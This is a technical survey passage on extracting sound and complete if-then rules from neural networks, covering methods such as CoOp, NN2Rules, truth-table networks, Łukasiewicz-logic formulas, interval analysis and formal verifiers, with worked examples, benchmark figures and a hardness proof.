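The joined rules stay sound if they pass the same worst-case test as the rules for unit G, except that each active hidden unit is given a minimum value instead of +1. If this minimum, or cutoff, is 0.5, the worst case for a rule that requires only h₁ to be active is h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = −1. The rule passes only if their sum, −0.5, reaches the output's threshold. The table shows the results of this test for the rule "if a and not b, then the output is active" at three thresholds, alongside the results of rounding the hidden units to +1 and −1.

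| Output threshold | Is the rule true? | Rounded values (sum 0) | Worst case with cutoff 0.5 (sum −0.5) | Worst case with cutoff 0.76 (sum −0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | yes | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| −0.3 | yes | keeps it | drops it | keeps it |
| −0.1 | no | keeps it | drops it | drops it |

Rounding produces a false rule in the last row, where the network's real sum of −0.233 falls short of the threshold. The worst-case test never produces a false rule at either cutoff, because the real sum can't be lower than the worst-case sum. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the test drops the true rule in the middle row and, by symmetry, the rule "if b and not a, then the output is active". The only remaining way to reach the threshold is for both hidden units to be active, which would require a and b each to be true and false at once. The extraction is therefore sound but far from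 complete, since it yields no usable rule even though the network is active on half of its inputs.

Raising the cutoff to 0.76 recovers both rules, because h₁ is never lower than that when a is true and b is false. This remedy is less reliable in a larger network. A unit with twenty inputs can have about a million different sums, and some of them are likely to fall just above its threshold. If the cutoff is low enough to count those cases as active, the assumed value is close to 0 and little can be proved from it, but a higher cutoff loses any rule that depends on inputs that activate the unit only weakly. Exact threshold units avoid this problem because every active unit has the value +1.

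In the 1998 report, Garcez and colleagues say that their way of combining the rules keeps soundness but that they "have to drop completeness". Soundness was the better property to keep for the uses they had in mind. An expert can trust every rule in a sound but incomplete set, and can run the network for the inputs that no rule covers.

More layers make the loss worse. Odense observes that extracting rules layer by layer lets errors accumulate from one layer to the next, and he suggests this is one reason few researchers have tried this approach on deep networks. A sound method doesn't accumulate false rules, but its worst-case assumptions grow more pessimistic with each layer, until few rules pass the test.

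### What the experiments measured

Garcez and colleagues tested the method on textbook examples and on real problems from computational biology and fault diagnosis. They reported that the extracted rules can reach very high fidelity to the network. According to *Experiments on Knowledge Extraction*, the chapter of their book on these tests, they kept the program as simple as possible and left out some features of the theory. The experiments therefore show that even a basic version could closely describe some networks of that period, but they don't test the full theory.

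Sound rules with the default "inactive" can err only by missing an active output, so 99% fidelity means that they miss an active output on 1% of the sample. With unsound rules, that 1% could also include false alarms.

How serious those misses are depends on how often the network is active. Suppose a fault detector raises the alarm on 30 of 1,000 sampled inputs, and a sound rule set accounts for 20 of those alarms. The rules match the network on 990 inputs, so fidelity is 99%, even though a third of the alarms are unexplained. An empty rule set would have 97% fidelity. The share of alarms that the rules explain, here two thirds, is a much better measure of how much they miss.

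Perfect fidelity on a sample can't establish soundness or completeness. If the network is rarely active, the sample may contain no active cases, and an empty rule set would then match the network perfectly on that sample.

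## How can a network be converted into exactly equivalent rules, neuron by neuron?

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay lost completeness when they joined rules about smooth units, because they could assume only the lowest value an active unit might have. Exact threshold units avoid this problem. For networks of these units, Bader and colleagues devised CoOp, named after the coalitions and oppositions it searches for. It extracts rules from each unit separately, then substitutes them into one another to produce a rule set equivalent to the whole network.

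### Coalitions and oppositions

CoOp first replaces every input that has a negative weight with its negation, so that a true condition always raises the unit's sum.

It then fixes some inputs as true, leaves the rest open and calculates the worst case:

smallest sum = (total weight of the fixed inputs) − (total weight of the open inputs)

If this smallest sum reaches the threshold, the fixed inputs are a coalition, meaning that they keep the unit active whatever the other inputs do. An opposition is a set of inputs that, when false, keep the sum below the threshold and the unit inactive even if all the other inputs are true. In unit G, which is active when C + 2D + 3E + 5F ≥ 4, a false F is an opposition by itself.

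Each minimal coalition gives the conditions of a minimal sound rule. A unit's minimal coalitions are also complete as a set, because the true conditions of any input that activates the unit form a coalition, and every coalition contains a minimal one. The same argument applies to oppositions and the inactive state. G has three minimal oppositions: F false, D and E both false, and C and E both false. Together with the two minimal coalitions, they cover all sixteen inputs without a default.

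CoOp avoids testing every set of inputs by sorting the inputs from largest weight to smallest and arranging the sets in a tree. For G the order is F, E, D, C. The empty set is at the top, and each step down adds an input that comes later in the order. The search goes down the leftmost branch first. When it finds a coalition, it skips everything below, because larger sets would only add unnecessary conditions. When a set and everything below it have failed, it skips the set's siblings to the right, because each of them has an input with a smaller weight in place of one with a larger weight.

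| Step | Inputs fixed as true | Smallest sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −11 | continue down |
| 2 | F | −1 | continue down |
| 3 | F, E | 5 | coalition, skip the three sets below |
| 4 | F, D | 3 | continue down |
| 5 | F, D, C | 5 | coalition |
| 6 | F, C | 1 | fails, nothing below |
| 7 | E | −5 | continue down |
| 8 | E, D | −1 | continue down |
| 9 | E, D, C | 1 | fails, skip the four remaining sets |

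The search tests nine of the sixteen sets and returns "E and F" and "C and D and F". It can stop after step 9 because E, D and C together give the largest sum possible without F, and that sum is too small, so every coalition must contain F.

Adding inputs in descending order of weight also ensures that every coalition the search finds is minimal. The last input added is the lightest, and the sum was too low without it. Removing any other input would lower the sum at least as much.

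Bader and colleagues tested the search on random units with up to 20 inputs. It visited only a small fraction of the tree, but the number of visited sets still seemed to grow exponentially, as the number of minimal coalitions does. A refined version stores the sum a branch would need to succeed. In G, this would rule out the branch that starts with E at step 7. The refined search visited about four sets per coalition found, and this ratio seemed stable as the units grew.

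### Substituting one layer into the next

In the full network that contains G, the inputs A and B feed the hidden units C, D, E and F, which feed the outputs G and H. CoOp finds these formulas:

| Unit | Active exactly when | Inactive exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| C | A or B | not A and not B |
| D | not A and B | A or not B |
| E | A and not B | not A or B |
| F | always | never |
| G | (E and F) or (C and D and F) | not needed |
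| H | not D, or F | not needed |

The algorithm describes an output in terms of A and B by replacing each hidden unit in the output's formula with that unit's own formula. G has two coalitions, and F can be dropped from both because it is always active. In the first, E becomes "A and not B". In the second, C and D become "A or B" and "not A and B", which together simplify to "not A and B". G is therefore active when exactly one of A and B is true.

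The formula for H contains "not D", so the algorithm uses the formula for D being inactive. This gives (A ∨ ¬B) ∨ true, which is always true. The algorithm therefore produces two rules for G and the single statement "H is always true", whereas naive extraction needed six rules.

Bader and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete. Each formula is true exactly when its unit is active, so replacing the unit's name with the formula doesn't change the expression's value on any input. The replacement stops because the network has no loops. The procedure doesn't need layers, so it works even on a network whose inputs also connect directly to the output.

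This argument requires exactness at every unit. If the list of coalitions for D were incomplete, its negation would wrongly classify D as inactive in the missing cases, and H could then get a false rule. Oppositions avoid this mistake because each one is true even if others are missing, so the result would be sound but incomplete.

Substitution is easy, but the resulting formula may be long and awkward to use. Multiplying out (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∧ B) gives two conjunctions, one of which contains both A and ¬A and can never be true. If a coalition contains three hidden units with ten coalitions each, multiplying out can give 1,000 conjunctions. Bader and colleagues therefore simplify after each replacement as well as at the end. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same difficulty for logical circuits. Its method turns each neuron into a circuit that a program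 can query efficiently, then connects the circuits as the neurons are connected in the network. The combined circuit is correct but may no longer be efficient to query, so the method needs a further conversion.

### When the units are smooth

Bader and colleagues double the weights after training, which makes smooth tanh units behave almost like switches, but only if their input sums are well away from the threshold. If a unit's sum exceeds its threshold by 1, its output is 0.76. One doubling raises this to 0.96 and a second to 0.999. If the sum exceeds the threshold by only 0.05, two doublings raise the output to just 0.20, and it takes five to pass 0.9.

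Treating such a unit as a threshold unit replaces 0.20 with 1, and substitution carries the error to the output. The final formula may therefore contain rules that are false for the trained network and miss rules that are true for it. A smooth output unit can be treated this way without error, because the class depends only on whether the unit's sum reaches the threshold.

Bader and colleagues sketched a more careful variant that sets a minimum value for active units, which should keep false rules out. But a unit whose output is between the cutoffs for "active" and "inactive" then counts as neither. Inputs that produce such outputs may end up with no rule, so the rule set may be incomplete.

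### Following linear functions through a ReLU network

Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, records the function each neuron computes, because a ReLU has no upper limit and so can't be read as true or false even approximately. A ReLU outputs either 0 or its sum unchanged, and the sum is a linear function of the neuron's inputs. The network's possible inputs can therefore be divided into regions, each described by a rule, within which the neuron is a fixed linear function of the original features. NN2Rules keeps a list of these regions and functions for each neuron.

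It requires categorical features that take exactly one value each, such as a tomato's colour and size. Numerical features must be sorted into bins before training. For every feature, the algorithm subtracts the smallest weight from all the weights in the group and adds it to the bias, which changes nothing because exactly one value in the group is 1. The two hidden neurons of the tomato network become:

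n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

No weight is negative now, so a feature that a rule doesn't mention adds at least 0, and the worst case is again easy to calculate. If the tomato is red, neither sum can be negative. If it is yellow, neither can be positive. Colour alone therefore divides the inputs into two regions:

| Region | n₁ | n₂ | Output sum, n₁ + n₂ − 1 |
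|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| red | medium + big | medium + big | 2·medium + 2·big − 1 |

The algorithm then applies the same analysis to the output within each region. For yellow tomatoes, the output sum is always −1, so the network predicts "not ripe". For red tomatoes, the sum is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and −1 if it is small. The final rules for "ripe" are "red and medium" and "red and big". Those for "not ripe" are "yellow" and "red and small".

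In this example, both hidden neurons have the same regions. In general, the regions differ and the algorithm has to intersect them, because the output is a single linear function only where every hidden neuron is also a single linear function. With p neurons and n regions each, there could be nᵖ combinations. NN2Rules keeps the work manageable by listing the features in every rule in a fixed order without gaps. Two rules then either conflict, or one begins with all the conditions of the other, so it is their intersection.

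This shortcut speeds up extraction but splits rules into fragments. A rule that depends only on size has to be repeated for each colour if colour comes first in the order. Lal and Mithal's version of the Adult Income dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has nine features. If a network used only the last feature, which has two values, the fixed order would make NN2Rules produce 54,432 rules for one output when one rule would be enough. Rule counts from NN2Rules are therefore not the smallest possible.

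Lal and Mithal tested the method on four datasets, using networks whose two hidden layers had just six and three neurons. They counted only the rules for positive predictions.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | Full rule list | "Support" list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
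| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

For Adult Income, the full list has seven times as many rules as there are distinct positive examples. A list that memorised those examples would apply only to them, while the full list gives the network's answer for every possible input. The Support list contains only the rules that at least one training example satisfies. This excludes about 96% of the Adult Income rules, which describe only how the network treats feature combinations absent from the training data.

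Every rule in a Support list is still sound, because it comes from the full list, but the shorter list is no longer complete. When no rule fires, the answer defaults to negative, so the list misses some of the network's positive predictions. On test data, the Support lists agreed with the networks on 99.2% of inputs for Adult Income, 95.9% for Contraception, 98.5% for Nursery and 94.5% for Cars.

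Agreement was much lower on some of the inputs that the networks got wrong, at 53.1% for Nursery and 53.8% for Cars. The Nursery list had lost only 38 of its 280 rules. These figures rest on few cases, since the Nursery network was wrong on only 1.2% of its test data, but they suggest that rules without training examples matter when looking for the causes of a network's mistakes.

NN2Rules also accepts sigmoid hidden units, but it treats each one as either on or off, so in that case its guarantee is subject to the same rounding error as CoOp's.

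### Networks built from small truth tables

CoOp and NN2Rules take the architecture as given. Another approach is to design the network so that exact rules are easy to extract. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Truth Table net. This network consists of filters, which are small sub-networks that the model applies to one stretch of the input after another. Each filter has at most nine binary inputs and one binary output. Inside, it can use ordinary weights and ReLUs, because nobody has to interpret its internal values. A program uses naive extraction, running the filter on all of its possible inputs (at most 512) and converting the resulting table into a short formula, which takes seconds at this scale.

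One example has five features: male, went to university, married, born in the US and born in the UK. A filter with four inputs is active only when the first three are false and the fourth is true. Applied to the first four features, it gives the condition "not male, no university, not married, born in the US". Applied to the last four, it gives "no university, not married, not born in the US, born in the UK". Here "not born in the US" is unnecessary, since nobody is born in both countries. The method removes it by marking impossible combinations as "don't care", which lets the simplification program assign them whichever output gives a shorter formula. The formula stays exact on every input that can occur, as long as the marked combinations are impossible.

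This method is called TT-rules and its formulas are called rules, but a single formula does not determine the prediction. Each formula adds or subtracts points, and the network predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. In the Adult Income model, more than eleven years of education earns a point, while another formula about birth in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua can take one away. "More than eleven years of education" is therefore not a sound rule for a high income. Obtaining sound if-then rules would require searching for the combinations of points that guarantee a positive total, the problem CoOp solves for a threshold unit.

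A second optimisation edits the trained network, so the formulas exactly describe the edited network but are no longer equivalent to the original. If two filters' truth tables agree on more than about 90% of entries, the program removes one filter and uses the other in its place. If they disagree on more than about 90%, it uses the other's negation instead. The table shows the combined effect of both optimisations on the authors' smaller models, with size measured as the total size of all the formulas.

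| Dataset | Accuracy before | Size before | Accuracy after | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 84.6% | 909 | 84.2% | 673 |
| Compas (criminal justice) | 66.4% | 343 | 66.4% | 155 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.4% | 22,000 | 56.5% | 15,000 |

After optimisation, the Adult Income model has about 130 rules and the Compas model about 13. These small models allow only simple votes in the final layer. Larger models with unrestricted voting weights reached 85.1% on Adult Income, but with 288 rules and a total size of 22,896, and 68.7% on Compas, but with 42 rules and a total size of 4,893.

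Before optimisation, the large models did about as well as ordinary deep networks on most of the datasets, although on Diabetes they reached 58.4%, compared with 60.3% for the deep networks. Restricting the filters therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss comes from making the model small enough to read. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that a generalised linear model offers a better balance, reaching 85.2% on Adult Income with 16 rules and a total size of 23.

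A successor, *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026), lets each node select its inputs during training instead of reading a fixed stretch of input. It limits every node to a few inputs from the start, because cutting connections afterwards damages what the network has learned. On a heart-disease dataset, the model reached an AUC of 0.931 with 11 literals, while a fully connected network pruned after training reached 0.902 with 155 literals. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking of patients, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

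Soegeng and colleagues use "don't care" more loosely, for every input combination that doesn't appear in the training data, whether or not it is possible. With six inputs per node, this cuts the average formula from 19.2 literals to 7.1. The short formula matches the node on every combination in the training data but may give a different output on a new one, so unlike the full formula, it is not sound for all possible inputs.

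The loss in accuracy varies widely by dataset. TT-Sparse scored 0.915 on an income dataset, against 0.923 for TabM, a leading deep network for tabular data, but on a forest-cover dataset it scored 0.855 against TabM's 0.980. All three authors are affiliated with a company that sells the method.

### Formulas with degrees of truth

Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1, so it can describe a neuron's numerical output directly. It defines its basic operations by arithmetic:

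¬x = 1 − x

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

For inputs of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". Values in between can give surprising results, such as x ⊗ y being 0 when x and y are both half true. All three operations are sums cut off at 0 or 1, and a clipped ReLU computes the same kind of sum.

In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) prove that every ReLU network with integer weights, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, computes exactly the truth value of some Łukasiewicz formula. A Łukasiewicz formula's truth value can rise gradually with the input, so Wurm's limit on networks with numerical outputs doesn't apply.

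Their algorithm first replaces each ReLU with one or more clipped units. It then removes one unit of weight at a time, using an identity that holds whenever x has the largest weight in the sum f and that weight is positive. Writing σ for clipping to the range from 0 to 1:

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊗ σ(f − x + 1)

For a neuron that computes σ(x + y + z − 1), this gives ((y ⊗ z) ⊕ x) ⊗ (y ⊕ z). With true-or-false inputs, the formula is true exactly when at least two of x, y and z are true. Finally, the algorithm substitutes the formulas layer by layer, as CoOp does.

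A neuron's formula can reach a length of 2ᵐ − 1, counting every occurrence of a variable, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 allow a length of up to 2,047. Formula length also depends on the network's architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei studied a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, applied s times in a row. A deep network that repeats the same layers gives a formula of length 4ˢ, or 1,024 for five repetitions. A network with one hidden layer that computes the same function gives a formula whose length grows doubly exponentially with s. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) attaches a formula to each unit and keeps the network's layers as they are, instead of merging everything into one formula.

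Trained networks rarely have integer weights. Zhang and Bölcskei extend the result to fractions by adding division to the logic, and to all real weights by adding multiplication by constants. The formula remains exact, but it contains numbers such as 1/√2 and is not much easier to read than the weights.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, instead pushes the weights to −1, 0 or 1 during training. A neuron with p weights of +1 and n weights of −1 is exactly an "and" if its bias is 1 − p, and an "or" if its bias is n. In both cases, the inputs with negative weights are negated. If every neuron meets one of these conditions, the formula for the whole network is exact. Integer weights alone aren't enough. For example, the neuron σ(x + y + z − 1) meets neither condition, so Leandro's procedure would look for the closest combination of two-input neurons. One candidate is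 "x, or both y and z", which is wrong when only x is true. Zhang and Bölcskei's identity shows that an exact formula exists, but this procedure can't find it.

Leandro also adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the layer's output. Each neuron that combines the two has two weights of +1 by design, so a bias of −1 makes it an exact "and" and a bias of 0 makes it an exact "or". The neurons inside the layer don't have this guarantee, so the complete formula can still be approximate.

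In his experiments on six datasets, Leandro counts one formula as fully exact. It comes from one of the robot puzzles, means "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour", and has an accuracy of 97.2%. A formula for heart disease also seems to qualify, since every active neuron he lists for it meets the conditions. It uses 5 of 22 inputs and was 85.0% accurate on the test patients.

That result was far from typical. In the main comparison, all ten runs with the same training method scored 60.0% on heart disease, because the networks gave every patient the same answer. The best of the three training methods averaged 60.7%, the same score as calling everyone healthy, since 37 of the 61 test patients were healthy.

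## How is a proposed rule proved, and how hard is the proof?

CoOp and NN2Rules derive their rules from the weights, so each rule comes with a reason why it is true. A rule can also start as a guess that someone then tries to prove. The guess may come from an expert, a decision tree trained on the network's outputs, or a single example. The source doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad guess will fail the proof.

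Rules are usually proved by contradiction. The prover assumes that the rule's conditions hold but its conclusion is false, then looks for an input that fits both assumptions. For the rule "if E and F, then G is active", the prover assumes that E and F are true and that G's weighted sum is below 4. But the sum is at least 5 whenever E and F are true, so no such input exists and the rule is sound.

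For a whole network, the search for a counterexample can end in three ways. The program may find one, which refutes the rule, or show that none exists, which proves it. It may also stop without doing either, in which case the rule could be true or false.

### Shrinking the intervals

Thrun's validity-interval analysis is a prover of this kind for ordinary networks with smooth units. It gives every unit an interval of allowed values. The rule's conditions set the input intervals, and the opposite of its conclusion sets the output interval. Every other unit starts with its full range, 0 to 1. The analysis then removes values from each interval that can't occur given the other intervals. If any interval becomes empty, no input can meet the rule's conditions and violate its conclusion, so the rule is proved.

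The analysis works on one layer of weights at a time, in two directions:

- The forward pass calculates the smallest and largest sum each unit can receive from the layer before it, and tightens the unit's interval to match.
- The backward pass starts from the intervals of the later layer. It calculates how small or large each earlier unit can be without pushing a later sum out of range.

Both passes use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Activation functions aren't linear, but the logistic function always rises with its input, so each interval for a unit's output corresponds to exactly one interval for its sum. Thrun's method converts between the two and gives the linear program only the sums. The passes repeat through all the layers, and the intervals converge because they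 can only shrink or stay the same.

A small ReLU network illustrates the passes. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x). The output is active if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.6. The sum is always 1, so the rule "the output is always active" is sound. To prove it, we assume that the sum is at most 0.6.

| Step | x | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
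| Forward | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 (assumed limit) |
| Backward | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Forward | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | at least 0.8, a contradiction |

In the backward step, neither hidden unit can exceed 0.6, because the other can't be negative. So x and 1 − x are both at most 0.6, which leaves x between 0.4 and 0.6. A forward pass alone would prove nothing, since it allows any sum from 0 to 2.

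### What the intervals leave out

Only intervals pass from one layer to the next, and an interval doesn't record how two units vary together. For example, suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and three hidden ReLUs that compute h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ + x₂. Its output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which is always 0, so the rule "the output is below 0.5" is sound.

The proof attempt starts by assuming the opposite, that the output is at least 0.5. The backward pass lowers the upper limit of h₃ from 2 to 1.5, and after that no interval changes. The values h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0 fit all the intervals, but no input produces them, because h₃ must be 2 when h₁ and h₂ are both 1. The analysis therefore finds no contradiction and fails to prove the rule, even though it is true.

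The analysis never proves a false rule, although it may fail to prove a true one. If a rule has a counterexample, the values the units take on that input lie within all the starting intervals. Each step removes only values that are impossible given the other intervals, so these values always remain and the rule is not proved.

Thrun knew about this weakness. He wrote that analyzing several layers at once could prove more rules, but he feared that an efficient method for doing so might also accept rules that don't describe the network accurately.

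### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

To find rules for his robot arm, Thrun started from individual settings of its five joints. A rule that covers exactly one setting is trivial to prove. His program then repeatedly widened the rule's intervals a little and proved the wider rule. The safe-position rule with limits of 90.5° and 27.3° grew from one such setting. It began with an upper and a lower limit for each joint, and the program removed eight of these ten limits.

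The program began a new rule whenever a randomly chosen setting was not yet covered. Thrun reports these averages, which include rules for both safe and unsafe positions:

| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun writes that covering more than half of the space takes 11 rules on average, but in the table even 100 rules cover less than half. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its description of the network also contains a slip, since it gives four inputs for an arm with five joints.

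On either account, the later rules add little. In the table, the last 9,000 rules raise coverage by only 22.8 percentage points. The rules also overlap a great deal, since ten non-overlapping rules of 9.79% each would cover almost the whole space.

The remaining gaps lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe. The boundary is curved, but each rule covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. Adding smaller boxes fills more of the space near the boundary, but Thrun points out that no finite number of them will fill it completely. For this network of about a dozen units, 10,000 sound rules still left 15.6% of the joint settings without an answer.

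### Splitting into cases

Modern verifiers keep track of how layers depend on each other by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input sum. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and one linear program can cover all the layers. In the example that interval analysis could not settle, every ReLU can be treated as on. The linear program then includes the equation h₃ = x₁ + x₂, and the contradiction follows immediately.

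The proof can be hard because the number of cases can reach 2ᵏ for k ReLUs. Verifiers reduce this number with branch and bound. For each case, they first calculate bounds on the output that are quick to compute. If these bounds rule out a counterexample, the case is proved. If not, the verifier splits the case on one more ReLU and repeats the process for each part.

In the main track of the 2026 neural network verification competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consisted of a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and the average time limit was about 140 seconds. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

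Most of the problems concern tiny changes to one particular input, which makes them rules with very narrow conditions, so a verifier can't be assumed to prove 94% of the rules somebody might want for a large network. Problems about a whole input space mostly use much smaller networks. One benchmark tests whether a safety property holds in every state a controlled system can be in, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another, ACAS Xu, has ten properties of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked the properties, the proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

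The difficulty of a proof depends on more than size. Kaulen used α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per rule, to check 60,000 narrow rules on six image classifiers trained to resist small changes. Overall, 5% of the checks ran out of time, but on one network 14% did.

Verifiers also have bugs. Of the 13 tools in the competition, eight gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early prototype did so 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and the winner once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded error, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A verifier's result is therefore only as reliable as its code, unless it also outputs a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

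### Rules about hidden neurons

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that uses data to generate rules for a verifier to check. The tool runs the network on many examples, records the values of the neurons in a late layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from these values. Every branch of the tree that ends in a single class becomes a candidate rule, with conditions on hidden neurons such as "neuron 12 is off and neuron 29 is on".

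Prophecy then takes the rule that covers the most examples and tries to prove it with a verifier called Marabou. For each other class, it assumes that class scores higher than the predicted one and looks for a contradiction. Finding a contradiction for every other class proves the rule.

Gopinath and colleagues give two examples from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. A rule for the digit 5, which covers 4,332 training images, took 15 seconds to prove. For a rule for the digit 2, which covers 917 training images, Marabou excluded six of the other nine digits in 20 minutes but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

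The quick proof, of the rule for 5, had little to establish. The rule's conditions are on the layer of ten neurons, which appear to be the scores of the ten digits. They require the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and cap the scores of eight other digits at lower values. The conditions alone therefore imply that 5 beats those eight, and the proof only had to exclude 9. The proof of the rule for 2 had more to establish, because that rule's conditions are on the layer of 32 neurons, which is further from the output.

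The proofs also don't cover all inputs. Prophecy limits each pixel and each neuron in the layer to the range of values it takes in the training images that support the rule. These ranges are extra conditions of the rule. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the neuron values to those of one example. If that fails too, it narrows the pixels to those of one image, which guarantees a proof but leaves a rule that covers only that image.

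Rules about hidden neurons mean little to a reader, as Thrun objected in 1995, but they can help prove rules that readers can understand. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a condition A on the input guarantees an output B. If a neuron pattern in the middle of the network guarantees B, the engineer still has to show that A guarantees the pattern, which involves only the layers up to that point. The proof that the pattern guarantees B can be reused for other rules with the same conclusion.

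### Rules from a single prediction

Candidate rules can also come from explaining a prediction. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a set of pixels whose values guarantee an image's class, however the other pixels change within their allowed limits. Such an explanation is a sound rule about all inputs within those limits that share the fixed pixel values.

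The standard search resembles Thrun's. It starts with every pixel fixed, which trivially guarantees the class. It then frees one pixel at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the class is still guaranteed. If it isn't, the search fixes that pixel again. If the verifier decides every check correctly, the resulting rule is sound and minimal. If some checks are inconclusive, the rule is still sound but may include unnecessary pixels.

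An image of 784 pixels requires 784 proofs, so Bassan and colleagues save time by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and add an interval wide enough to cover the resulting error. Whatever they prove about the smaller network also holds for the original. If a proof fails, they test the counterexample on the original network, and if it doesn't hold there, they undo some of the merging and try again.

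The table shows the average time per image and the share of explanations from Anchor, the sampling-based tool, that passed the same check. The network sizes are approximate.

| Images | Weights | Time with the full network | Time with merging | Anchor explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 million | 208 s | 122 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% |
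| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% |

Anchor took about a second or less per image, while a proved explanation took between two minutes and almost three hours, even with merging. Explanations for the traffic-sign network took the longest, although it is much smaller than the CIFAR-10 network, so the number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a proof is.

The rules are long. When Bassan and colleagues stopped the search, the explanations still contained an average of 204 of 784 pixels for digits (after 100 seconds), 308 of 1,024 for CIFAR-10 (after 1,000 seconds) and 231 of 1,024 for traffic signs (after 10,000 seconds).

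The rules also cover very little. The free pixels could change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, and by at most 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, one step is about 0.004, so a limit of 0.01 allows two steps up or down and a limit of 0.001 allows none. Each CIFAR-10 rule then covers exactly one image that an ordinary image file could store. The proof also covers the values between steps, but such a rule is nearly worthless to a reader who wants to know how the network treats other pictures.

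### Why the worst case is hard

Wurm proved that the general problem of checking a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks of threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1. The result holds for both ordinary and M-of-N rules.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For a rule, the evidence is a counterexample. When inputs are real-valued, Wurm instead uses a list of which ReLUs are on and which conditions hold, from which a linear program can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists. No one knows of such evidence for a "yes" answer. Checking a rule is also co-NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. A method that always checked rules in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore prove that P equals NP.

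The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is 3-SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each an "or" of three literals, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. An example with two clauses is

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r)

Wurm's network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Write f for clipping a number to the range from 0 to 1, which a few ReLUs can do. The network is built in three stages:

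1. For each input x, it computes f(2x − 1) for the literal "x" and f(1 − 2x) for "not x". At least one of the two is always 0, so a variable can't count as true and false at once.
2. For each clause, it adds up the values of the three literals and clips the sum. The result is 0 if all three literals are 0, and it is never more than 1.
3. For q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

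The output is 1 only if every clause is 1. In the example, setting p to 1 and q and r to 0 makes both clauses 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If no choice of values satisfies the puzzle, at least one clause is 0 for every input, so the output is always 0.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is sound exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who can check this rule can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The rule is simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network. The VNN-COMP organisers use a similar construction to test verifiers, turning 100 random puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks and checking whether the tools answer correctly.

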